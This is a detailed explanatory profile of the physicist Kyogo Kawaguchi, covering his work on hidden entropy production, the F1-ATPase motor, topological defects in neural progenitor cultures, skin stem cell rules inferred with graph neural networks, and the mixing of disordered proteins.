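# Kyogo Kawaguchi: from nonequilibrium physics to the study of emergence in neural networks

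## Physics training in Tokyo and the study of energy loss in small systems

Kyogo Kawaguchi is a Japanese physicist who studies living matter. He is a Chief Scientist at RIKEN, a national research institute in Japan, and an associate professor at the University of Tokyo. His name comes up in discussions of AI because of a 2024 paper he wrote with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Robert Dick and Hidenori Tanaka. The paper modelled the sudden appearance of abilities in neural networks as a phase transition, an abrupt collective change like the freezing of water. That year he also gave an invited talk on phase transitions "from intracellular condensates to language models", according to *Kawaguchi Kyogo*, his entry in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

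Kawaguchi began with a narrower subject in the physics department of the University of Tokyo, studying how much energy very small machines waste and how much of that waste an observer can detect. In fiscal 2014 Kawaguchi was one of four doctoral students there to win a research award from the School of Science, according to the department's *Annual Report 2014* (2015). Masaki Sano, who headed the department at the time, ran a laboratory that studied small nonequilibrium systems, active matter (collections of units that move under their own power) and the physics of living things. Kawaguchi and Sano wrote together on how efficiently autonomous systems convert free energy, and later on cultures of neural cells. Research fellowships from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public funding agency, supported Kawaguchi's theoretical papers on entropy production and on a molecular motor.

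### Equilibrium, entropy production and phase transitions

A cup of hot coffee left in a closed room cools until it reaches the temperature of the air. After that, nothing visibly changes. The molecules still move, but each microscopic process happens as often as its reverse, so a film of them would look just as plausible played backwards. Physicists call this state equilibrium.

A nonequilibrium system is one that a steady supply of energy or matter keeps from settling into that balance. Every living cell is an example, but using up energy does not by itself make a thing alive. Rivers and the weather are also nonequilibrium systems, as Kawaguchi points out in a statement for the Inamori Foundation's *The 2026 InaRIS Fellows Selected!* (2026), which announced a fellowship for Kawaguchi and for Takahiro Sagawa, a long-standing co-author.

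Entropy production is the rate at which a process creates entropy. It measures how irreversible the process is and how much energy it dissipates as heat that cannot be recovered as work. In a system small enough for random jolts from surrounding molecules to matter, physicists can define it for individual sequences of events. At steady state, the entropy a sequence produces is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the same sequence in reverse. This is zero if the two are equally likely. It can be negative in a single run, because a small system occasionally follows a sequence that is less likely than its reverse, but the average over many runs is never negative, which is the small-scale form of the second law of thermodynamics.

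A phase transition is a qualitative change in a system's collective state as a control variable, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. Above about 770 °C, heat makes these magnets point in all directions, so they cancel out. Below that temperature, neighbouring magnets line up, and their average alignment grows from zero. This average is an order parameter, a measured quantity that shows whether a particular kind of order has formed. The force between two neighbouring atoms is the same just above 770 °C as just below it; only their collective arrangement changes. For a system in equilibrium, physicists can predict the phase by finding the state of lowest free energy. They have no comparably general rule for nonequilibrium systems, which include all living matter.

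### Hidden entropy production

Nobody can follow every molecule in a cell, so physicists track a few variables, such as the position of a bead or the shape of a protein, and ignore the rest. This simplification, called coarse-graining, can make a system that is dissipating energy appear to be at rest.

A ring of three states, A, B and C, gives a simple example of entropy production in a steady state. Suppose the system jumps clockwise at rate 2 and anticlockwise at rate 1. By symmetry it spends a third of its time in each state, so across each link the clockwise flow is 2/3, the anticlockwise flow is 1/3 and the net flow is 1/3. A clockwise jump is twice as likely as its reverse, so it produces ln 2 of entropy (in units of Boltzmann's constant). The three links together produce entropy at a rate of 3 × 1/3 × ln 2 = ln 2, or about 0.69 per unit time.

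If the observer's microscope cannot tell B from C, the two appear as a single state, D. The system leaves A for D by either route at a total rate of 3, and it spends a third of its time in A, so the flow from A to D is 1. The flow back is 2 × 1/3 from C plus 1 × 1/3 from B, which is also 1. An observer who treats both routes as one transition therefore finds no net flow and an apparent entropy production of zero, missing all of the actual 0.69. The waiting times would not reveal it either, because what happens after each return to A does not depend on what came before, and the record of As and Ds has the same statistics forward and backward in time.

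Kawaguchi and Nakayama (2012), in *Fluctuation Theorem for Hidden Entropy Production*, named the missing quantity and proved an exact law for it. (Yohei Nakayama was also in the Tokyo physics department; the paper came out in *Physical Review E* in 2013.) Call the variables that the observer keeps x and those that the observer drops y. Let Σ be the total entropy that one run of the full system produces, and Σ̃ the total that one would compute from the path of x alone. The hidden entropy production is the difference, Ξ = Σ − Σ̃. It varies from run to run, and its average over runs satisfies

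⟨e^(−Ξ)⟩ = 1

provided that all the variables keep their values when time runs backwards. Positions and chemical states do; a momentum does not, because it changes sign. It follows from a standard inequality for averages of exponentials (Jensen's) that the average of Ξ is zero or positive. Under this condition, then, dropping variables can lower the average entropy production but never raise it. The equality is stronger than that inequality, since it also ties down the fluctuations: unless Ξ is always zero, some runs must have a negative Ξ.

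One can check this on the ring. The coarse record gives Σ̃ = 0 in every run, so Ξ = (n₊ − n₋) ln 2, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise jumps. In a time t, these are independent Poisson variables with means 2t and t. The clockwise jumps contribute a factor of e^(−t) to the average of e^(−Ξ), and the anticlockwise jumps contribute e^t, so the average is 1, even though the average of Ξ grows as t ln 2.

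Multiplying the probability of a full path by e^(−Ξ) gives the probability of the reversed path times a ratio of coarse probabilities. Summing over the hidden variables turns the reversed full path into a reversed coarse path. Most of the factors then cancel, leaving the total probability of all coarse paths, which is 1. This cancellation requires the condition that reversing time leaves the final probability distribution unchanged. The condition always holds when the variables are only positions, but when they include momenta, the distribution must be symmetric between each momentum and its opposite.

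Kawaguchi and Nakayama worked through cases on both sides of this line. In the first, two variables, x and y, each feel a spring-like pull towards zero, and each also pushes on the other with a force of strength f that no energy landscape could produce. When y moves much faster than x, it drops out of the equation for x, which then describes an ordinary particle on a spring, in equilibrium, with no trace of f. Yet the full system still produces hidden entropy at an average rate of f²/γk, where γ is the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. A large gap in time scales usually justifies dropping the fast variable, but here doing so gives the wrong energy loss even though it predicts the motion of x correctly.

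The counterexample is a variant of the multibaker map, a row of squares in which a fixed rule stretches, cuts and restacks the contents of each square and passes half to each neighbour. The rule is deterministic and reversible, and the full system produces no entropy. An observer who records only which square a point occupies soon sees a random walk, which spreads out irreversibly and does produce entropy. Coarse-graining has raised entropy production from zero to a positive value, so the average of Ξ is negative and the equality fails. This happens because the model has a velocity label that flips under time reversal, and the distribution differs between the label's two values. The model is artificial, but it bears on the old puzzle of how irreversible laws arise from reversible mechanics. Kawaguchi and Nakayama concluded that any derivation of such laws in which entropy production rises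 must involve an asymmetry of this sort.

In the two-variable example, Ξ coincides with what physicists call housekeeping entropy production, the entropy produced by holding a system in a nonequilibrium steady state. Speck and Seifert had proved an equality of the same form for that quantity in 2005, and Kawaguchi and Nakayama added the general setting and the condition. Their result constrains the statistics of Ξ but doesn't give an observer a way to calculate Ξ from the coarse record, which is impossible for the ring. Testing it requires an experiment that records all the variables, so that some can be left out of the analysis and the results compared. Mehl, Lander, Bechinger and colleagues had just built one, described in *Role of Hidden Slow Degrees of Freedom in the Fluctuation Theorem* (2012). They drove two magnetically coupled colloidal particles and analyzed the track of only one.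 Its apparent entropy production had nearly the symmetry that theory predicts for the whole system, at least over short times. They defined apparent entropy production differently from Σ̃, but Kawaguchi and Nakayama noted that the same apparatus could measure Ξ. The difference in definition turned out to matter, because Uhl, Pietzonka and Seifert calculated in *Fluctuations of Apparent Entropy Production in Networks with Hidden Slow Degrees of Freedom* (2017) that the symmetry seen in the colloid experiment does not last over long observation times.

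### Where a molecular motor loses its energy

F1-ATPase is a rotary protein motor about ten nanometres across. It is part of the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. A ring of subunits surrounds a central shaft. The ring makes ATP when something else turns the shaft, but if ATP is supplied instead, the ring splits it and turns the shaft by 120° for each molecule. Experimenters observe the rotation by attaching a bead to the shaft.

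In the experiments that concerned Kawaguchi, the free energy of one ATP molecule, Δμ, was about 18 times the thermal energy k_BT. With no load on the motor, all of it ends up as heat, which can leave by two routes. The external dissipation, Q_ext, goes into the water through the rotation of the shaft and bead. The internal dissipation, Q_int, leaves through the ring as it changes shape during the chemical reactions. Shoichi Toyabe, Eiro Muneyuki and colleagues had measured Q_ext in 2010 without observing the ring directly. They compared the random jitter of the bead with its response to a small push, which have a fixed relation in equilibrium. They then used an equality that Takahiro Harada and Shin-ichi Sasa derived in 2005 to convert the departure from that relation into heat. Nearly all of Δμ left through the rotation of the shaft and bead, and the internal dissipation stayed close to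 zero whether the motor turned fast or slowly.

Thermodynamics does not explain this, because the second law and the fluctuation theorems constrain the sum of Q_ext and Q_int but not how that sum divides. Kawaguchi, Sasa and Sagawa (2013) looked for an explanation in how the chemistry depends on the angle of the shaft. Their study, *Nonequilibrium dissipation-free transport in F1-ATPase and the thermodynamic role of asymmetric allosterism*, appeared in the *Biophysical Journal* in 2014.

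Their model has one continuous variable, the angle x of the bead, which jitters in an energy well U_n(x). Here n counts the ATP molecules used so far. Binding a new ATP (and releasing the spent ADP) switches the bead to the next well, U_{n+1}(x), which has the same shape but sits 120° further on. Let E(x) = [U_n(x) − U_{n+1}(x) + Δμ]/k_BT, the energy that a switch at angle x releases, in thermal units. Thermodynamic consistency fixes the ratio of the forward to the backward switching rate at e^E, but leaves the individual rates open. Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote them as

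forward rate ∝ e^(qE), backward rate ∝ e^((q−1)E)

with q between 0 and 1. At q = 1, the angle controls the binding of ATP and has no influence on the reverse reaction. At q = 0, ATP binds equally well at any angle, and the whole dependence falls on the reverse reaction. They called the q = 0 case the totally asymmetric allosteric model, allostery being the control of a reaction at one site of a protein by the shape of the protein elsewhere.

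When ATP is plentiful, switching is so fast that it balances out, the wells merge into a single tilted slope, and Q_int vanishes whatever the value of q. The value of q matters when ATP is scarce and the motor turns slowly. In the numerical results, Q_ext stayed near Δμ only for q close to zero and fell well below it once q exceeded about 0.1.

Almost nothing is lost inside the ring because the only switches that last are those near the angle where E = 0, and a switch there releases no energy. A slow motor spends most of its time near the bottom of a well, and at q = 0 ATP usually arrives there. But a switch at the bottom of the well would require far more energy than thermal motion supplies, so the reverse reaction follows almost at once and the ATP drops off again. The effect needs a minimum concentration of ATP, which in the model is about 0.1 micromolar for a bead of 0.3 micrometres.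 The speed levels off only above 5 micromolar, and ordinary experiments are comfortably above the minimum.

Kawaguchi and colleagues gave two reasons against a more direct explanation of the same low loss, in which ATP binds only at the angle where E = 0. First, that angle shifts with Δμ, so the binding site would have to readjust whenever the chemical conditions changed, yet the measured loss is small at different values of Δμ. Second, such a motor would respond in mirror-image ways to torques above and below its stalling point, whereas the measured response curve is asymmetric. The q = 0 model reproduces that curve.

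Other groups' measurements of how fast ATP binds at different angles gave further support. They convert to values of q between 0.07 and 0.12, which are low, as the theory requires. However, the conversion assumes a simplified shape for the wells, and the top of the range reaches the region where the model begins to behave less well. The model also contains no molecular detail, so it cannot explain how the protein produces this asymmetry.

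The model makes a testable prediction. When a torque is strong enough to drive the motor backwards, so that it makes ATP, the q = 0 motor behaves like a q = 1 motor running forwards. Its internal loss should therefore be large at low concentrations of ATP and ADP. Toyabe and Muneyuki had already measured a small loss under torque, but at high concentrations, where the model predicts the same loss for every value of q.

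## Topological defects in cell cultures and the years at Harvard Medical School

Kawaguchi had used other groups' measurements to study the molecular motor, but for his next study he grew and filmed the cells himself. He already knew the biology through Ryoichiro Kageyama, who worked on neural stem cells at Kyoto University and had co-written a 2013 paper with him in *Science* on how such cells choose their fate. With Masaki Sano, they now studied how the cells behave in a crowd. *Topological defect launches 3D mound in the active nematic sheet* (Kawaguchi, Kageyama and Sano, 2016) credits all three with designing the experiments, and Kawaguchi with carrying them out and doing the analysis. In a Japanese description of the laboratory he later set up at RIKEN, his group says that they do experiments as theorists because they want a theory that covers the problems peculiar to living things,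 and they think the shortest way to one is to collect good data first.

The May 2016 preprint lists Kawaguchi at both the University of Tokyo and the Department of Systems Biology at Harvard Medical School. He was still a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard in July 2017, when he and Sano described the work in *学部生に伝える研究最前線* (2017), a University of Tokyo column that explains research to undergraduates. The National Institute of Informatics grant database lists him at RIKEN from fiscal 2018. Japanese agencies funded the cell study and Kyoto University helped with the cell sorting, so the project probably began before he moved to Harvard.

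### Nematic order and its defects

Long, thin objects that crowd together on a surface tend to line up with their neighbours. Kawaguchi and Sano gave the example of dry noodles on the bottom of a pan. Physicists call this alignment nematic if the objects share an axis but have no preferred direction along it. Unlike noodles, cells use energy to move, and a collection of elongated, self-driven units aligned in this way is called an active nematic.

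The order parameter must stay the same when a cell's head and tail are swapped. If one averaged the cells' directions as arrows, two parallel cells facing opposite ways would cancel out. Physicists therefore double each cell's angle θ, which gives both cells the same direction, and average cos 2θ and sin 2θ over a small patch. These averages make up a two-by-two matrix, the order tensor Q, which is zero where cells lie equally at all angles and largest where they all share one axis.

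Over most of a dish the alignment varies smoothly, but at some points, called topological defects, no direction fits. A defect's charge is the number of turns the alignment makes along a small anticlockwise circle around it. Half a turn is possible because it brings the alignment in a nematic back to itself. The charge is +1/2 if the alignment makes half a turn anticlockwise and −1/2 if it makes half a turn clockwise.

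In a Japanese review, *トポロジカルな点が導く、細胞の集団運動*, the physicist Kazumasa Takeuchi points out that both patterns are visible on a fingertip. A +1/2 defect is the horseshoe-shaped loop. It also resembles a comet, with lines that run parallel in the tail and arch over at the head, where they lie across the comet's axis. A −1/2 defect is the small triangle where three sets of ridges meet. When a +1/2 defect runs into a −1/2 defect, both disappear and the lines become smoothly aligned.

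Defects in cell cultures were already known. The review *Active nematics* (2018) traces their recognition to Elsdale's observations of fibroblasts, the cells that maintain connective tissue, and to later work by Hans Gruler's group on pigment cells and others. Physicists also knew that +1/2 defects in active nematics move on their own. But according to Kawaguchi and Sano, nobody had reported the moving units themselves gathering at defects or escaping from them, even in theory or simulation. They were surprised to see this in their own films.

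### Mounds in a culture of neural progenitors

The cells were neural progenitors from fetal mice. These stem cells give rise to the cells of the brain and spinal cord. Kawaguchi grew them in a flat layer on coated glass, with a fluorescent marker in each nucleus, and took an image every five minutes. He filmed two cultures of different densities for 24 hours each and followed 61 randomly chosen cells in the sparser culture and 169 in the denser one.

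At 1,100 cells per square millimetre, the cells wandered like amoebae. At around 3,000, they had lengthened and lined up, and they slid past one another in both directions along their common axis. Each cell in the dense culture reversed about every three hours. Kawaguchi and colleagues established this by comparing how long a cell kept its direction of travel with how long it kept its axis. The direction became unpredictable within hours, but the axis hardly changed, so the cells were turning back along the same line. Reversals happened within a single phase of the cell cycle, so they were not triggered by passing from one phase to the next.

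The preprint gives the cells' speed as about 40 micrometres per second. This is almost certainly a mistake for micrometres per hour, because at the printed speed a cell would cross the 2.3-millimetre field of view in a minute. Physics Today's *Biological tissue can behave like a liquid crystal* (2017) gives a speed of tens of micrometres per hour.

In a uniformly aligned area, these back-and-forth movements cancel out on average, but near the defects they did not. Cells moved towards the head of each comet-shaped defect, where they piled up into a three-dimensional mound, and away from the −1/2 defects. The version published in *Nature*, *Topological defects control collective dynamics in neural progenitor cell cultures* (2017), reports the same two effects and adds that the aligned pattern extended about as far as the stream of migrating cells in the adult brain.

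To test whether mounds formed only because cells divided faster there, Kawaguchi and colleagues took the ratio of the density near each defect to the average over the whole image. This removed the general growth of the culture, 0.03 to 0.035 per hour. The relative density still rose at +1/2 defects and fell at −1/2 defects, at rates comparable to that general growth or larger. Without flow, cells would have had to divide at about twice the normal rate at +1/2 defects and almost stop dividing at −1/2 defects. Kawaguchi and colleagues concluded that cells must be flowing into +1/2 defects and out of −1/2 defects.

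The density curves average only four +1/2 defects and five −1/2 defects, all from one dish. That is enough to show a difference in sign, but weak evidence for the curves' exact shape. A larger study of a different tissue, published within weeks, makes the crowding at +1/2 defects more credible. Benoit Ladoux and colleagues grew sheets of dog kidney cells and found that the great majority of cells squeezed out of the sheet came from comet-shaped (+1/2) defects, as Physics Today reported. Force measurements showed that cells in the comet's tail pressed against those in its head for hours beforehand. When the group grew a star-shaped sheet, which placed most of these defects near the tips, more cells came out there.

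### Why cells gather at one defect and leave the other

The theory starts from a balance of forces:

γv = −ζ∇·Q

Here v is the average velocity of the cells at a given place, γ is the friction they meet and ζ is the strength of their activity. The term ∇·Q measures how the alignment changes from place to place. Where all cells lie parallel, it is zero and there is no net flow, but where the pattern bends or fans out, the cells' pushes no longer cancel. Kawaguchi and colleagues took ζ to be positive, which corresponds to an extensile material, one that pushes outwards along its long axis. The direction of flow around the +1/2 defects supported that choice, as did the correlation between fluctuations in density and alignment in areas without defects.

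Around a comet-shaped +1/2 defect, the resulting force points from tail to head on all sides. If friction were the same in every direction, the defect would move but cells would not accumulate there, because as many would leave a circle around it as entered.

Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore let friction depend on alignment, so that cells move easily along their neighbours and less easily across them. In the tail, the force acts along the cells and they move fast. In the head, the cells lie crosswise and the same force meets more friction. Kawaguchi and Sano compare the head to a wall that the cells build and that then blocks them. More cells enter the head than leave it, so the density there rises.

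The same rule explains why a −1/2 defect loses cells. The force points outwards along the three lines where the cells point at the centre, and inwards between those lines, where the cells lie across the direction of the force, so cells move out more easily than they move in.

Far from the centre, the average speed of this inward or outward flow falls as 1/R, where R is the distance. The circumference of a circle grows as R, so about the same number of cells crosses every circle per hour. The area inside grows as R², however, so the density changes at a rate proportional to 1/R²:

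ρ±(R, t) ∝ exp[±D(t − t₀)/R²]

with the plus sign for +1/2 defects. The constant is D = 2ζS₀δ/[γ₀(1 − δ²)], where S₀ is the degree of alignment away from the defect, γ₀ the average friction and δ the strength of its dependence on direction. If either ζ or δ is zero, D is zero and nothing accumulates.

The measured rates have opposite signs at the two kinds of defect, as the formula requires, but they vary less sharply with distance than the theory predicts. Kawaguchi and colleagues suggested that the random spreading of cells and the slow movement of the pattern, which they had left out, could explain the discrepancy. They had also assumed a value for how strongly friction depends on direction and had not fixed the time scale, so the comparison tests the sign and rough form of the effect but not its size.

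They ran the same analysis on C2C12 cells, a mouse cell line that can develop into muscle. These cells also lined up and formed both kinds of defect, but the density around four defects of each sign showed no relative change. This suggests that the shape of a defect is not enough to collect cells, and that how the cells move also matters. Kawaguchi and colleagues pointed to contact inhibition, the tendency of many cells to stop moving and dividing when tightly packed, which is weak in neural progenitors.

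The direction of flow may be another reason. *Crisscross multilayering of cell sheets* (2023) reports the flow around 350 +1/2 defects in C2C12 cultures during the first ten hours after the cells had covered the surface. Cells at the core moved towards the tail, the opposite of what neural progenitors do. This means ζ is negative in the equation, which would make cells leave +1/2 defects instead of gathering there. So the control differed from the neural cultures in at least two respects, and four defects may have been too few to reveal a slow loss of cells.

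### Later tests of the mechanism

Uwamichi, Li and colleagues, including Kawaguchi and Sano, tested the force balance directly in *Experimental identification of force, velocity, and nematic order relationships* (2024). They grew neural progenitors on a soft silicone gel and measured the forces the cells exerted on it. Across the whole culture, not just at defects, the force was proportional to ∇·Q in size and lay along the same line, but it pointed the opposite way from the active force in the equation. In their interpretation, each cell pulls inwards on the surface to crawl, while the crawling of the whole population adds up to an extensile flow.

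They then measured the flow itself on glass, averaging cell velocities over almost 22 hours. The simple equation did not describe the flow across the alignment, so Uwamichi and colleagues added terms quadratic in Q and a term for cells spreading from dense areas to sparse ones. In their best fit, friction across a perfectly aligned group of cells is nearly twice the friction along it. This supports the first study's assumption, although the difference in friction was inferred from the fit and not measured separately.

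The first theory also did not explain why nobody has seen chaotic patterns in neural progenitors, since a simple extensile nematic should bend more and more until its pattern becomes chaotic. The added quadratic terms suppress this bending while still allowing density to build up. The fit is excellent except very close to the core of a defect, where the mounds form.

*Integer topological defects offer a methodology to quantify and classify active cell monolayers* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), again with Kawaguchi and Sano as co-authors, describes a case that is harder for the theory to explain. The team used microfabricated patterns to impose +1 defects, around which the alignment makes a full turn. In an aster all the cells point at the centre, in a target they lie in rings around it, and a spiral is in between. According to the 2016 equation, extensile cells should move into an aster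 and out of a target, but the neural progenitors moved into all three. Kawaguchi wrote on Bluesky that this "seems at odds with expectations for an extensile active nematic". Turning every cell through 90° changes an aster into a target but does not change the sign of the quadratic terms, so these terms may be part of the explanation.

Experiments on other cells show that a defect has no fixed effect on density:

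- Takuro Shimaya and Takeuchi found that both +1/2 and −1/2 defects attract cells in colonies of *E. coli* that cannot swim, as described in JST's *トポロジカルな点が細菌を引き寄せ、コロニーの三次元成長を促進する* (2022), a release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. They attributed this to the way the bacteria tilt out of the surface.
- In simulations of multiplying cells, *Proliferating Nematic That Collectively Senses an Anisotropic Substrate* (2025) found low density at both.
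- Kaiyrbekov, Endresen and colleagues (2023), in *Migration and division in cell monolayers on substrates with topological defects*, saw density change around defects in fibroblasts without any change in how the cells crawled. They argued that the pattern altered the shape of the cells and so their rate of division, the explanation that Kawaguchi and colleagues had ruled out for neural progenitors.

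The surface can affect how even a single type of cell behaves at a defect. In *Surface functionalization modulates collective cell behavior at integer topological defects*, Awasthi, Murali and colleagues (2025) grew mouse fibroblasts on concentric ridges. The cells moved towards the centre where they stuck weakly to the surface and along the rings where they stuck firmly. The review *Mechanics of compression-driven morphogenesis* (2026) associates half-integer defects of both signs with converging flow and crowding. This is too broad, because neural progenitors leave −1/2 defects.

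It is also unclear how much of this happens inside an animal. In the embryo, neural progenitors stand side by side in columns rather than lying flat as they do on glass. Kawaguchi and Sano thought it natural that organisms would use alignment and movement, as well as chemical signals, to steer cells, but this was a conjecture. Kawaguchi's group has since studied the heart, where alignment has an obvious function. In April 2026 his RIKEN laboratory announced a preprint by Kawahira, Yamamoto and colleagues, written with the Nakano laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, on topological defects and chirality (the difference between a pattern and its mirror image) in the heart's contraction.

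### Stem cells in living skin

Kawaguchi also worked with Allon Klein, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, and Valentina Greco, a stem cell biologist at Yale, to study skin in the body. The outer layer of skin constantly sheds cells, and stem cells at its base replace them. Some of the stem cells' offspring stay at the base as stem cells, while others differentiate, taking on a specialised role, and move up towards the surface. These two outcomes have to balance, or the skin would thicken or wear away.

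This balance could arise in two ways. Stem cells might divide at their own pace and crowd their neighbours out of the base layer, or a stem cell might leave first and a neighbour then divide to fill the gap. The number of stem cells stays the same either way, so researchers have to follow the same cells over time, rather than count them at one moment, to see which event comes first.

The group used live imaging of mouse skin to follow individual stem cells and their neighbours. In *Homeostatic Epidermal Stem Cell Self-Renewal Is Driven by Local Differentiation* (2018), which RIKEN includes among Kawaguchi's main publications, Mesa, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that differentiation comes first. A stem cell leaves the base layer, and a neighbour then divides to replace it.

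This rule resembles the voter model in physics, in which each site on a grid holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies a neighbour. In skin, family lines of cells take the place of opinions. When a stem cell leaves and a neighbour's daughter cell replaces it, the neighbour's line gains a site. Patches of related cells grow this way, and a line that loses its last stem cell cannot come back. Kawaguchi had studied a model of this type with Hiroki Yamaguchi and Takahiro Sagawa in 2017.

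## Leading a laboratory at RIKEN, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 RIKEN appointed Kawaguchi in the first round of its Hakubi Fellows programme, which lets early-career scientists lead independent teams on ambitious research of their choice. He set up the Nonequilibrium Physics of Living Matter team in Kobe. He has also been an associate professor at the University of Tokyo since 2024, according to the National Institute of Informatics. The Hakubi team closed in March 2025 (RIKEN BDR, *Nonequilibrium Physics of Living Matter RIKEN Hakubi Research Team*). The next month Kawaguchi moved to RIKEN's Pioneering Research Institute (RIKEN, *Investigating the link between genes and vertebrae in tetrapods*, 2025), where he is Chief Scientist of a new laboratory with the same name. In September 2026 the group announced that the laboratory would officially move from Kobe to RIKEN's campus in Wako, near Tokyo,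 in October.

The Hakubi team had six members when BDR Times' *Peek-a-Lab-oo* profiled it during the COVID-19 pandemic: Kawaguchi, three researchers with physics backgrounds and two technical staff with biology backgrounds. They rebuilt chromatin (DNA packed together with proteins) in the test tube, observed single molecules under the microscope and filmed cultured cells over long periods. They also did machine learning, simulations and pure theory. The team said it had no technology to boast about and its one unusual feature was trying to do everything within its reach. When the pandemic delayed experiments and microscope parts, they worked on theory and on data they already had. The group now also has an assistant professor, a postdoctoral researcher and five graduate students in Tokyo.

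From 2022, Kawaguchi often used the word "rules" in the titles of his invited talks, such as "Probing the rules of interaction in biological agents". His group has looked for such rules in skin, proteins and skeletons.

### How neighbouring cells affect a cell's fate

Kawaguchi's earlier skin study, which found that stem cells divided to replace neighbours that had left, covered only the mouse's hind paw. Its method assumed that one cell's behaviour prompts its neighbours to act, so it could not detect a cell holding its neighbours back. Researchers also did not know whether departure came before division in skin elsewhere on the body. In *Probing the rules of cell coordination in live tissues*, Yamamoto, Cockburn and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that would find the rules without researchers having to guess them first.

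They used a graph neural network, a machine learning model whose input is a set of nodes joined by links. Each node was one cell in one frame of a film. Links joined cells that touched, and also joined each cell to itself in the next frame. The links between frames forked where a cell divided and ended where it left the base layer. From four successive frames, the model predicted whether each cell in the last frame would next divide, leave, or do neither. In the paw, frames were 12 hours apart, and about 9% of the cells divided and 9% left in each interval. The training and test data came from separate patches of a single mouse's paw, each with more than 200 cells over 15 frames.

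Each node has a list of numbers, which the network updates by combining it with the lists of linked nodes. The network first works backwards in time, so that a cell's earlier nodes record whether it later divided or left. It then combines the lists of touching cells, and finally passes the result forwards to the last frame. Each cell's final list reflects its own history and that of its neighbours, and the network converts this list into a score for each of the three outcomes.

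At first the model also received each cell's area and the brightness of a fluorescent marker for one phase of the cell cycle. Yamamoto and colleagues judged the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). For division, this is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen cell that went on to divide higher than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. According to Schätz and Sugawara (2026) in *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics*, the best results were about 0.9 for division, 0.75 for no change and 0.6 for leaving.

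The high score for division is little evidence of how cells influence one another, because a cell grows before it divides, and its size may show only that it has already committed to dividing. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore removed the strong predictors step by step. Without area and the marker, the predictions were worse but still better than chance, so the pattern of contacts and family links was itself informative. They then hid the number of neighbours, which is higher for large cells, and the target cell's own record, which had indicated its age, because a newly born cell is unlikely to divide again soon. With only the neighbours' behaviour as input, the model's predictions were still better than chance.

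They used integrated gradients to find out which behaviour mattered. This technique shifts one input gradually and adds up the resulting changes in the output score. The total is positive if the input makes an outcome more likely in the model's prediction, and negative if it makes the outcome less likely. They also gave every cell a random number as an extra input, which showed how large a total could arise from noise alone.

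In the paw, a neighbour's departure 24 hours earlier raised a cell's score for division, in agreement with the earlier finding. The analysis also showed that a cell was less likely to leave just after a neighbour had left. This effect was new, and the older method would have returned zero for it because that method compares divisions with departures among a cell's neighbours.

Cells in the ear, which they filmed once a day, followed the same rule as those in the paw. They also followed a second rule, that a cell was more likely to leave and less likely to divide after a neighbour divided. The older method confirmed this difference between the two tissues. Yamamoto and colleagues suggested that crowding could explain the difference. The paw has about 26,000 cells per square millimetre and the ear 14,000, so a cell in the paw may be able to divide only once a neighbour has made room.

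They checked the method on simulated tissue in which they had set the rule. In the first version, a random cell left and one of its six nearest neighbours divided a day later. The second reversed the order, and the third mixed the two equally. The method recovered the rule each time. In the mixed version the AUC was low, as it was for real skin, so a model that predicts individual cells poorly can still reveal the right rule. But none of the simulations included the new effect in the paw, where one departure makes another less likely. That finding rests on correlations in one animal, and an experiment that removes chosen cells would be a stronger test.

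Schätz and Sugawara tried to rerun the analysis four years later. The published code ran to the end after they installed missing packages by hand and switched to an older version of Python. However, the documentation did not describe the expected output, so they could not confirm that their results matched the paper's. The checklists they applied came out after the paper, and they credited Yamamoto and colleagues with sharing both code and data before such standards existed.

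### Which disordered proteins mix and which separate

Cells sort many of their molecules into condensates, which are droplets without a membrane. Different kinds can sit side by side without merging. Many of the proteins involved have disordered regions, stretches of the chain that do not fold into a fixed shape. In *Predicting heteropolymer interactions*, Adachi and Kawaguchi (2024) asked whether the sequences of two such regions are enough to predict if they will share a droplet.

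The usual way to find out is to simulate the chains as strings of beads, one for each amino acid, with a known force between each pair of beads. Whether two whole chains attract or repel depends on the second virial coefficient, B, which is negative when attraction wins. Calculating B exactly means averaging over every shape the chains can take. Adachi and Kawaguchi replaced that average with a sum:

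B ≈ Σ v(a, b)

Here a runs over the amino acids of one chain and b over those of the other, and v is the virial coefficient that pair would have if the two amino acids were not part of chains.

They tested the sum by using it to predict the Boyle temperature, at which B is zero and attraction and repulsion cancel. For more than 250 sequences of 50 amino acids, mostly from human proteins, the predicted temperatures had a correlation of 0.82 with those from simulations. But the sum depends only on which amino acids a chain contains, and their order also matters. When Adachi and Kawaguchi sorted a sequence alphabetically, so that identical amino acids were grouped together, its Boyle temperature rose.

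They therefore took the amino acids two at a time and summed over pairs of adjacent beads. This raised the correlation to 0.94. The new sum overestimated the attraction, so they corrected it by multiplying the forces by 0.75. The same factor worked when they switched to a different set of forces. The predictions were least reliable for chains with long blocks of charge.

Whether two proteins separate depends on how strongly each attracts the other compared with its own kind. For chains of equal length, and leaving out a constant factor, the measure is

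χ₁₂ = B₁₂ − (B₁₁ + B₂₂)/2

Suppose B is −10 between two copies of either protein and −6 between the two different proteins. Every pair attracts, but χ₁₂ is +4, and the proteins should separate because copies of the same protein attract each other more strongly than different proteins do. If χ₁₂ is strongly negative, the proteins should mix more evenly than they would by chance, which Adachi and Kawaguchi call hypermixing.

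They tested this by simulating 200 chains of each of two proteins, at a temperature low enough for either to condense alone, and measuring how often neighbouring chains were of the same type. The rank correlation between this score and χ₁₂ was 0.67, which is high enough to pick out promising pairs but too low to be relied on for any single pair. They also used the simpler sum to design partners that should separate from a given protein, and most of them did.

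The theory also explains why separation is rare. In the simpler version, χ₁₂ depends only on the difference between the two proteins' compositions:

χ₁₂ ∝ −(n₁ − n₂)ᵀ v (n₁ − n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ list the fraction of each of the 20 amino acids and v is now the 20 × 20 table of pair values. Most differences make this negative or close to zero. A difference in charge makes it strongly negative, since opposite charges attract. It is clearly positive only along directions in which v has a negative eigenvalue, and none of the three force models they examined had more than two of these. In the model they studied most closely, one direction amounts to exchanging charged amino acids for aromatic ones (those with a ring-shaped side group). The other exchanges both of these for amino acids that interact weakly.

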